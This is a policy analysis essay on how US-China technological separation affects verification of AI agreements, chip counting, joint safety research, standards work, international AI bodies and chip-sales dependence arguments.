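Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production without offering proof. The US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the US government built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Soviet secrecy made that race worse. But the launch of the satellite Sputnik, which everyone could see, also sped up a race, because the two countries were closely matched.

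These cases illustrate the model but don't test it well. South Africa's secret nuclear programme, for example, represents a small gap with a capable leader, even though South Africa was far behind the superpowers in nuclear weapons.

For the US and China, the effect of better information about capabilities depends largely on whether officials believe that a lead of a few months would be decisive. Those who expect AI to speed up its own development often believe this. If officials do, public scores that put Chinese models three months behind could make both governments more reckless. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, certainty about what it takes to build superintelligence may also encourage a confident leader to race. Nobody has measured *m* for AI, so better information could be good or bad.

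Both information models describe races without an agreement. Two governments that have made a deal each need to know whether the other is keeping it, which is different from knowing how good the other's AI systems are. An inspector can count chips without learning anything about the AI systems that run on them. Knowing less about a rival's abilities may or may not be dangerous, but being unable to check whether the rival is keeping a promise clearly makes an agreement harder.

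### When inspection is itself a threat

Governments could in principle replace lost knowledge by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that governments usually refuse because inspectors also learn things that would help an attacker.

In their model, a country under an arms agreement can try to build weapons in secret. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it hasn't yet succeeded, monitoring reveals it with probability τ. Let *W* be what the country would gain from success compared with being caught and punished, *S* what the two countries together save by having the agreement, and δ the weight they put on the next period compared with this one. The country can be induced to comply when

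δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ δ × λ × *W* − *k*

A country has reason to comply with an agreement when the largest reward for compliance it stands to lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, exceeds what it expects to gain by cheating. Better monitoring raises that chance, so for any expected gain from cheating, there is a minimum amount of monitoring that makes an agreement work.

Inspections can show where a country is weak as well as whether it is cheating. An agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but if inspections reveal too much, the inspecting country gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. No agreement is possible when the inspections needed to deter cheating would reveal that much. If inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, it could always allow enough of them, however strong the temptation to cheat.

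Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors. To prove that it had stopped, Iraq would have had to open Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that protected him, while the US government was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

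Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have exposed how few supplies it had.

When the US and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987, they found a way to verify the ban while limiting what inspectors could see. The US government had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

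The largest AI data centres are hard to hide, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a shopping website. Most of these chips are in commercial buildings, which should make inspection less sensitive than at a military base. Still, those buildings may hold a company's most valuable models, its customers' data and some government work. An exact list of the buildings would also help anyone who wanted to destroy a country's AI capacity.

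Coe and Vaynman suggest that neutral inspectors, better sensors and more open societies would all ease the problem. The US and China could use the first two, but neutral inspectors help only if both governments trust them to keep secrets. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that political change at home, such as a new leader, can also make arms control possible by creating uncertainty.

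### Counting chips from the factory

Most plans for checking compliance with an AI agreement start with chips, because few companies make the key parts. TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors. Only ASML makes the lithography machines used to produce them, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives reasons to track chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Hidden data centres may be hard to find, while the chip supply chain is narrow. Developers are also learning to spread training across several sites, so modest data centres could together do the work of one large one.

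The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the US and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). DeepSeek used about three times that limit to train its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

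Within 120 days, each country would have to place every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. It would submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. Inspectors would follow new chips from the production of memory and processors, through packaging and testing, to a declared data centre. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

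With full production records, the accounting is simple:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips counted at declared sites

The limit of 16 H100-equivalents is a compromise. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, because small clusters are harder to find. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident. Running at half their peak speed, these chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

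### What changes when China makes its own chips

China's domestic production means that anyone counting chips has to cover a second set of factories. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and noted that Huawei was building its own factories. Scher and colleagues acknowledge China's growing supply chain but still think inspectors could monitor production. That is plausible for future output, since advanced chip factories are large and China has few of them, but a record of past output is much harder to obtain.

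Factory capacity is a poor guide to past output. SemiAnalysis calculated that if SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. But a die is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory, and outsiders don't know how much Huawei has. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That estimate assumes Huawei uses stockpiled memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes as well as Chinese memory. With Chinese memory alone, the figure could be about 1 percent. Estimates of Huawei's output therefore depend heavily on the size of memory stocks that the Chinese government has strong reason to keep secret.

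Smuggled chips add a different kind of uncertainty, because TSMC and Nvidia know that they made these chips but not where they went. The top of Epoch AI's estimated range is more than five times the bottom. Export controls caused this gap in the records, since buyers would have had little need for smugglers if Nvidia could have sold to them openly.

An uncertain chip count could hide a lot of computing power. Suppose China has made about a million Ascend 910C chips, but outsiders can only narrow the number to a range of 400,000. If China declared the bottom of that range and the true number were at the top, 400,000 chips would be undeclared. DeepSeek researchers found that this chip performs about 60 percent as well as an H100, according to CFR, so the undeclared chips would equal about 240,000 H100s.

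| Margin of error | Largest number of undeclared chips | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1% | 20,000 | 12,000 | About a day |
| ±5% | 100,000 | 60,000 | About 5 hours |
| ±20% | 400,000 | 240,000 | About 70 minutes |

The times hold only if the chips work together as efficiently as the 16 H100s in the draft treaty's calculation. Thousands of chips spread across the country would be slower, but even at a tenth of that efficiency, the hidden chips could exceed the training limit within days.

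Counting chips alone therefore cannot enforce the treaty. To be sure that China had no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside the declared sites, outsiders would need to know its output to within about 13 chips in a million. A count can only put an upper limit on the size of a secret programme. The 16-chip rule is still useful because it lets an inspector who finds an undeclared cluster of 27 Ascend 910Cs establish a violation without having to show what the chips were doing.

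### Checks that work without shared suppliers

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the methods in eight proposals for international AI agreements. They divide verification into keeping monitored chips from being misused, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They think that if dangerous models came to need much less computing power, finding hidden chips would become impossible before the other two tasks, which governments could still manage.

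Of the main methods for all three tasks, only sales records depend on the two countries sharing suppliers:

| Check | Needs shared suppliers? | Needs the rival's consent? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Yes | No | Show who owns the chips, but often not where they are |
| Tracking from the factory | No | Yes, at its own factories | Misses chips made earlier |
| Satellite images | No | No | Miss most small sites |
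| Power records | No | Usually | Data centres can look like other large users |
| On-site inspection | No | Yes | Inspectors must know where to go |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | No | Partly | Few people know about a small site |

Satellites are best at detecting large data centres because of the cooling equipment these sites need. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below.

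Epoch AI's study of Horinger shows that this kind of observation works on a site full of Huawei chips, without sales records. Chinese chips may be easier to find because they use more electricity. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems.

Power records also become less useful as sites get smaller. The world has perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have the same steady demand for power as data centres, and a foreign government would usually need the local utility's help to see the records.

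These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government disguised its data centres. Their figure of 10,000 for ordinary sites rests on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Satellites will also miss more as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, training that takes 10,000 H100s today would take about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. This is why their draft treaty would restrict some AI research as well as chips. A ban on research is even harder to check, although they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough to make interviewing them practical.

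On-site inspection could catch much of what the other methods miss, and inspectors don't need to know who made a chip. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often replace monitoring technology that isn't ready, such as chips with built-in limits. For example, inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model together than when running a finished one, so slow cables would allow a data centre to serve users but not to join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, much as the missile sensor worked without revealing designs.

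Interviews and whistleblowers have long been used in other fields, but they would probably work less well in China. A foreign government can't easily protect an engineer there who reports a secret data centre, and separation leaves fewer engineers with contacts abroad.

### How much is lost, and what could replace it

If the Institute for Progress's projection is right, about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2027 will come from chips that leave no American sales record. The share will be larger if the November rule pushes more companies towards Huawei. Outsiders can't trace smuggled chips to an owner either. So separation is making it harder for the US government to count a large share of China's chips, but the government can still find the biggest data centres.

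Separation deprives the Chinese government of less information than it does the US government. It presumably never had access to Nvidia's order books, and it can still watch American data centres by satellite and read what their owners publish.

Separation also makes some checks easier. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls concentrate computing power in fewer countries, so an agreement would need fewer governments. The November rule may also create new records, because American companies can avoid some license requirements in Southeast Asia by reporting their shipments.

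Selling chips freely would restore the sales records, but only for future sales, and it would put many more chips in China for inspectors to monitor. Sales records also don't show how a chip is being used, so an agreement to limit training would need inspectors in both countries even under free trade.

The larger drawback of separation is that it replaces checks the US government can make alone with checks that need China's permission. Coe and Vaynman found that countries mostly agreed to arms limits they could verify without inspectors, and rarely to limits that required them. As Chinese chips replace American ones, an AI agreement comes to require inspectors, which makes it harder to reach.

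Access to Chinese factories would do the most to replace the missing records. Inspectors could compare the declared chip total with the wafers processed, usable dies and memory delivered to look for undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that once every new chip enters a monitored site, governments need to search for hidden ones only at the start of an agreement. Any chips missed in that search would matter less over time, because AI chips usually stay useful for only a few years.

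Sales records for foreign memory could provide an outside check on those factory records for a while, because Huawei still uses foreign memory and the companies that make it know how much they sold before the controls took effect. Epoch AI expects Chinese factories to close much of the memory gap by 2030. After that, outsiders would have to rely on Chinese records for nearly every part of the chip.

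## Safety research, technical standards and international bodies

Making AI safer takes methods for testing and controlling models, which inspectors can't provide by counting a rival's chips. Countries share these methods through joint research, technical standards and international organisations. Separation has hurt joint research and standards work, partly by accident. For international bodies, the US government's objection to global rules is a bigger obstacle than separation.

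### Joint research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and has stayed ahead, although the data are complete only through 2022. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

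A more recent count, in WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI*, found authors from both countries on 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. The number rose slightly, but the share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent. The reporter used an OpenAI coding model to search the author lists and checked as many results as possible by hand, so counting errors could explain a difference this small.

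The decline is clearer over a longer period. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications and found that US-Chinese collaboration in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 to less collaboration between the two countries.

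*The Securitization of Science* (2026) finds that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields it examined, but politics may not be the main cause. The fall was largest in psychology, at 17.3 percentage points, and smallest in engineering, at 2.7. If restrictions on sensitive technology were driving the decline, engineering should have fallen most. The paper instead attributes the decline to the growth of Chinese science, which meant researchers there needed foreign partners less often. This is a convincing explanation of the general trend, but it doesn't rule out a political effect, because visa refusals and fear of investigation can affect psychologists as well as engineers. The pandemic also closed borders during this period.

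Some of the damage would not show up in these counts for years. An American computer science professor told The Wire China that his university now struggles to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. Former students and their advisers write many of the joint papers, so having fewer Chinese students today will probably mean fewer co-authors in the 2030s.

Chinese and American researchers still use each other's work without writing papers together. WIRED found that 292 of the conference papers with Chinese authors used the transformer, a model design from Google, and 63 papers with American authors used Alibaba's Qwen models. China also has a large AI safety field. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page, 6,772 English-language safety papers from 2019 to 2024 had Chinese authors, compared with 11,829 that had American authors. Chinese output grew by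 365 percent over the period and American output by 66 percent.

### What rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues judge joint safety research by four risks: it might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than it helps one's own side, expose secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival an opening for sabotage. Of the four areas they examined, they found verification methods and shared protocols less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations.

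Research on verification largely avoids the first two risks. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used does not improve the model, and both sides can limit what it reveals to facts they have agreed to disclose. The Open Skies Treaty set similar limits. Its members could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

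The other two risks need more care. Designing a tamper-proof device for AI chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips, and a partner could build in a backdoor that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Joint work also has an advantage over separate work, because a government is more likely to trust a device that its own engineers helped design.

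Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule about which test results should stop a release. They mostly record what both sides already know, so sharing them transfers little capability and reveals few secrets, and neither side needs access to the other's systems. The US-Chinese incident channel needs this kind of protocol, because neither government has said what counts as an incident.

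The main danger with protocols is that countries and companies try to write standards that favour themselves. One incentive is that World Trade Organization members are supposed to use international standards instead of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues describe Chinese organisations pushing standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and then enforcing them on foreign companies in China. But they consider this an exception, and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

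Evaluations, which test what a model can do, are harder to share. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques for this can also make the model more useful. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" improved results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. Anyone who wants a model to have a dangerous skill can also use a good test of that skill as a target. Tests of hacking ability may reveal weaknesses in real networks, and joint testing may require giving a rival privileged access to models and equipment.

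Rivals could still share tests for false or biased answers, or jointly study why test scores are often unreliable, without revealing much. But the two governments want to discuss how to test advanced models before release, and the tests that matter most for that purpose are the riskiest to share.

Bucknall and colleagues reasoned from examples and did not measure these risks, so other experts might rank the areas differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, also treats some areas as safe, comparing them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for the same customers.

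### When better brakes let a rival drive faster

Sharing a safety method can increase danger even if it reveals nothing secret. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) illustrates this with permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The US government shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. But American officials did not want to share the locks with Pakistan because they feared that it would feel more secure in its control of its weapons and keep them in a more ready state, raising the overall risk.

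AI could present the same problem. Suppose a shared method makes each use of a system 25 percent less likely to cause an accident. If the rival then uses the system a third more often, the expected number of accidents is unchanged (0.75 × 4/3 = 1). If it also uses the system in more dangerous settings, a smaller increase in use would cancel the benefit. RAND is particularly concerned about military systems, which a government might hold back while they are unreliable and deploy once they are slightly better.

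How serious this is depends on whether fear of accidents holds the rival back. It probably doesn't with consumer chatbots, which Chinese companies already release quickly and in large numbers, but it may well do so with weapons.

Some safety research also helps developers directly. Training a model on human ratings can make it more honest, but a developer can use the same technique to make it follow Communist Party ideology. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which are most valuable to developers who are short of chips. Chinese researchers would probably discover most of this on their own in time, but RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up.

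RAND therefore prefers talks on less technical subjects, such as managing risk and reporting incidents. American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before they discussed the locks, which made cooperation easier. American experts lacked such ties with China and Pakistan, which hindered sharing even where conditions favoured it. If AI is similar, the loss of personal contact could be one of the more lasting harms of separation.

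### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) is more willing to share technical methods. His rule of thumb about a method that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable accounts for the capability given away, but not for the extra use that worries RAND. A fuller version would also account for whether the rival is likely to use its models over a third more as a result, which would outweigh the safety gain.

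Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, calls his broader approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own AI safer because it considers that necessary for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials would still meet to warn each other about new threats and share ways of testing for them, but binding agreements would be welcome rather than required.

He thinks these meetings can work without trust. An American official can't simply believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to take a risk seriously, but a few hours of detailed discussion often make clear whether the other side has thought about the risk and worked on safeguards. Without such contact, each government is likely to assume that the other is ignoring safety to win, which gives it a reason to do the same.

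The parallel approach suits measures that a country would want even if its rival did nothing. For example, a country has reason to test whether its own models can help people make biological weapons, because those models could harm its own people. But the approach would not produce a pause in training if the two countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because governments acting separately would both continue. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

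He also rejects any deal in which China does more on safety in return for looser chip controls, arguing that safety work done as a half-hearted concession would fail. This argument is persuasive for research and testing, which depend on people trying hard to find problems, but less so for a limit on computing power, because inspectors can check whether a country has complied regardless of why it agreed.

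Parallel work on AI safety in the US and China requires very little trade, and the US government could pursue it while keeping every chip control in place. But researchers and officials need to be able to meet and read each other's work.

### How the Huawei listing disrupted standards work

Trade restrictions can interrupt this contact unintentionally. In May 2019 the US government added Huawei to the Entity List. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) explained that the license requirement covered technology shared inside international standards bodies as well as goods. Huawei took part in many of these bodies, so an American engineer who described a design to a committee that included Huawei staff might have been breaking the law. Some American companies pulled back from the work as a result.

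This was the opposite of what the US government wanted, because the committees could continue without the Americans and Huawei would have more influence. In June 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) rewrote the entries for Huawei and 114 foreign affiliates so that companies could share some technology for standards work. The Commerce Department said the listing should not keep American companies out of that work "despite Huawei's pervasive participation", according to Baker McKenzie's *US Commerce Department Authorizes the Release of Certain Technologies to Huawei*.

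Companies replied that they were still unsure what they could do in standards bodies that included other listed organisations, according to HSToday. In September 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore announced a second exemption, which covered everyone on the Entity List. It also included some software and, for the first time, defined the "standards related activity" that it allowed.

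The US government thus repaired the damage while keeping the restriction in place and Huawei on the list. This weakens the claim that export controls must harm technical cooperation. But the first repair took 13 months and the second more than three years, and AI developers now go through several generations of models in that time. American companies also had a strong reason to complain, because they were losing influence. A restriction that harmed only joint safety research would have fewer powerful critics, so officials might take longer to fix it.

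In March 2026, the organisers of NeurIPS made a similar mistake, though the government had issued no new rule. Their 2026 conference handbook linked to a broad US sanctions database, which appeared to ban researchers from Huawei and dozens of other Chinese organisations. Four days later they withdrew the ban. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and explained that, after a misunderstanding with its lawyers, it had linked to far more restrictions than it had to follow.

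Despite the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology, an influential national body, kept its decision not to pay for researchers to attend. UDN's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議* reported that papers from the 2026 conference would no longer count automatically as achievements in the association's programmes, although authors could apply to have them recognised. Researchers could still submit papers and attend with other funding, but a Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues would stay away for fear of looking "politically incorrect". Chinese scientific bodies also began asking organisers of domestic conferences how to make those conferences more competitive.

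Even if an American exemption makes cooperation legal again, Chinese institutions may not be willing to rely on it. The conference opens in Sydney on December 6, 2026, so it is too early to know how many Chinese researchers will stay away.

### How similar the two countries' rules are

American and Chinese safety rules overlap a good deal, although the two governments have never written any together. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal experts, most of them from 2023 or later. They judged how closely the two countries agreed on each subject:

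| Agreement | Risks | Ways to manage them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Bias, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, systems that are fragile or hard to explain | Outside audits, licensing, watermarks, model evaluations, adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, limits on inputs, pilot schemes |

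Most of the strong agreement is on points few people would dispute. When discussing dangerous capabilities, the two sides sometimes used similar words for different ideas. A Chinese state think tank tested models for information on hazardous chemicals, but classed it as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. American officials asked how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than the internet already did.

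Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and both countries' rules have changed since. Much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation removed part of the overlap, and it resulted from an American election rather than from trade.

The Chinese government has moved closer to the American view of dangerous capabilities. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, now in version 3.0, is guidance for companies and standards writers, not a law. The first version, from September 2024, warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people might one day lose control of AI. Chinese officials adopted this language while American chip controls were in force.

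The bigger difference now is how much each government requires. According to Sheehan, China makes developers register and test many of their models and has detailed rules on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots. RAND noted that all three Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting.

The main federal guide in the US, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary. Camp and Bachman (2025) point out in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the framework gives limited advice on dealing with the risks it helps companies identify. California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Federal officials have also used export controls to decide, case by case, who can use certain American models.

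Chinese companies and officials got some of their ideas simply by reading American documents. The internet company Tencent, for example, described American model evaluations in a white paper. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn in the same way from China's system of registration and technical standards, without copying its censorship.

Shared written rules make talks easier because officials can start from similar ideas. They aren't evidence that both governments enforce the rules equally, or that either would apply them to its own military.

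### International bodies

In November 2024 the US government launched an international network of AI safety institutes with nine partners, but not China. The members tried out joint tests of AI models. Excluding China from the tests is easier to defend than excluding it from the whole network, because evaluations are among the riskier things to share. Members could have discussed safety plans or how to define incidents with Chinese experts at much less risk.

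Chinese researchers set up their own AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. Its founders included people from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe it as a pivotal step for China's governance of frontier AI in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

By then the US government was losing interest in the original idea. It renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by December the international network had also dropped "safety" from its name, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Unofficial contact continued. In March 2026, for example, researchers from the American Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare their countries'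 rules for frontier AI.

China prefers to work through the United Nations. In 2024 it co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in the UN General Assembly, even though the US chip controls had been in place for well over a year. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can establish shared facts and the dialogue gives every country a place to speak, but neither can make binding rules.

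In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Chinese government wanted to base in Shanghai. It could give poorer countries a voice and access to technology. It would also give China influence over rules and standards, which is one reason American officials would be wary of it. Camp and Bachman found that the American and Chinese governments disagree about how large a role the UN should have and what values the rules should reflect.

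In Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed any worldwide regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Separation explains little of the US government's opposition to global AI rules. The Trump administration has objected to rules from friendly governments too. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned an audience mostly of allies that too much regulation could paralyse AI development. The US government can also cite rivalry with China as an argument against global rules, but there is little reason to think it would accept them if American companies could sell chips freely in China.

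### What third countries can choose

Most countries will buy advanced AI from abroad. Europe and Central Asia went from three state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in 2018 to 44 in 2025, while South Asia, Latin America, and the Middle East and North Africa had no more than eight each, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 8 Policy and Governance* (2026). Suppliers' terms will therefore determine many of the safety measures in countries that buy AI from abroad.

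Two suppliers give a buyer a choice of terms. Suppose American AI is worth *V*ᴬ to a country after paying for it, and Chinese AI is worth *V*ᶜ. Each supplier also sets safety conditions, such as checks on users or limits on risky applications, which cost the buyer *B*ᴬ and *B*ᶜ. The country will choose the Chinese supplier when

*B*ᴬ − *B*ᶜ > *V*ᴬ − *V*ᶜ

So the American supplier can impose stricter conditions only while its product's extra value to the buyer is at least as large as the value those conditions take away. If American AI is worth 10 more to the buyer but its stricter conditions take away 12, the supplier loses the sale. The same is true of a Chinese supplier with strict conditions, so each has a reason to loosen its terms whenever the other does.

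Chinese open-weight models add to this pressure. They are often far cheaper, which reduces or removes the American advantage in value. A developer also can't enforce safety conditions on a model that runs on someone else's computers.

With only one AI supplier, buyers would have to accept its conditions or go without. The supplier could then require high safety standards everywhere, which is the best governance argument for keeping one country dominant. But nobody could make the supplier follow the same standards. Buyers couldn't threaten to go elsewhere, and the supplier's government could reject a treaty or suddenly change the terms. The US government did the latter in June 2026, when allied countries lost access to two Anthropic models.

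Competition between suppliers doesn't always lead to weaker rules, because some buyers want strict ones. According to Stanford HAI, governments in sub-Saharan Africa had adopted 71 measures requiring companies to keep data within a country by the end of 2024, while those in North America had adopted only three. A government with two possible suppliers can more easily enforce such a demand. But having a choice of suppliers helps mostly with risks the buyer itself bears. A country has much less reason to pay for safeguards against a cyberattack or an epidemic that would mainly hurt people elsewhere.

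The US once had stronger ties than China with other countries' researchers, which may have made US standards easier to spread. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found significant research links between the US and 46 countries from 2017 to 2021, compared with 17 for China, mostly neighbours and allies. Those figures predate the spread of Chinese open-weight models, so they are weak evidence of which country's products a government would choose now.

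An open market between the US and China would not by itself stop suppliers from competing to offer looser terms, because companies from both countries would still sell to other countries. The two governments would have to agree on minimum conditions for exports. The US and the Soviet Union did this for nuclear exports as founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, even while Western governments were restricting sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc.

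That is good evidence that rivals can agree on terms for third countries while trading little with each other. Similar terms for AI would be harder to enforce, because a government can stop a reactor at the border but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. China would have to restrict what its labs publish, and the US would have to accept limits on its exports that it could no longer change alone.

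## Whether selling chips freely would keep China dependent on American technology

Some supporters of chip sales think the US would have more say over China's AI industry if that industry ran on American hardware. As head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang argued for years that Chinese developers should keep building on American technology, and free-market writers have drawn political conclusions from his argument. If they are right, an open market could help governance more than export controls do.

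Supporters of selling chips freely argue that if Chinese developers buy American chips and write their programs with Nvidia's software, they will stay with those chips because switching would be expensive. This dependence, supporters argue, would help the US government learn more about what the developers are doing and give the Chinese government a reason to listen when American officials propose common rules.

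Huang mostly argued for the early steps. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an April 2026 interview, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang*, that half of the world's AI developers were in China. He compared Nvidia's chips to x86 and ARM, two families of processors that are hard to replace because people have written so much software for them. Michael Daugherty, who runs a cybersecurity education foundation, argued for the political step in a March 2026 column for RealClearMarkets. He wrote that when rivals rely on American chips, Washington keeps "visibility, influence, and the ability to shape global standards".

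Nvidia would earn a lot from the policy Huang recommended. China provided $17 billion of the company's $130.5 billion revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia’s China market share fallen to zero* (2025). Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026) reported that Huang owned about 3.6 percent of Nvidia when he stepped down. Companies that oppose selling chips to China have interests too. In a column for Fox News, the economist Stephen Moore accuses Anthropic of lobbying against the sales because it fears Chinese competition.

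### How Nvidia's software discourages switching

CUDA is the software platform that lets programmers use Nvidia's chips to do many calculations at once. Nvidia has spent nearly two decades adding tools and ready-made code to it. An AI developer usually works in a framework such as PyTorch, which relies on CUDA libraries to multiply large tables of numbers and pass data between chips. These libraries use kernels, small programs that tell the chip how to carry out each operation.

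A developer who switches to another company's chips needs a substitute for each of these parts, adjusted to the new chip's memory and connections. Engineers who know CUDA well have to learn other tools. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) describes Chinese chips as less reliable than Nvidia's, mainly because their software is less mature, which makes training on them slower and more expensive.

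Most of this work has to be done once, however many chips the developer buys. Suppose that moving costs *F*, the developer spends *X* a year on chips, and the new chips do the same work for a fraction *s* less. The move pays for itself within *T* years if

*s* × *X* × *T* > *F*

As a hypothetical example, suppose switching to new chips costs $200 million and the new chips are 10 percent cheaper. A company that spends $50 million a year on chips would need 40 years to recover the cost, while one that spends $5 billion a year would need less than five months.

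This helps explain why some of Nvidia's largest customers have moved much of their work to other chips. *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, a September 2025 article published by Just Security and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives two examples. Google DeepMind once depended on Nvidia chips but now trains its Gemini models on Google's own. Anthropic also began on Nvidia chips, but by then it had shifted most of its computing to chips from Amazon and Google.

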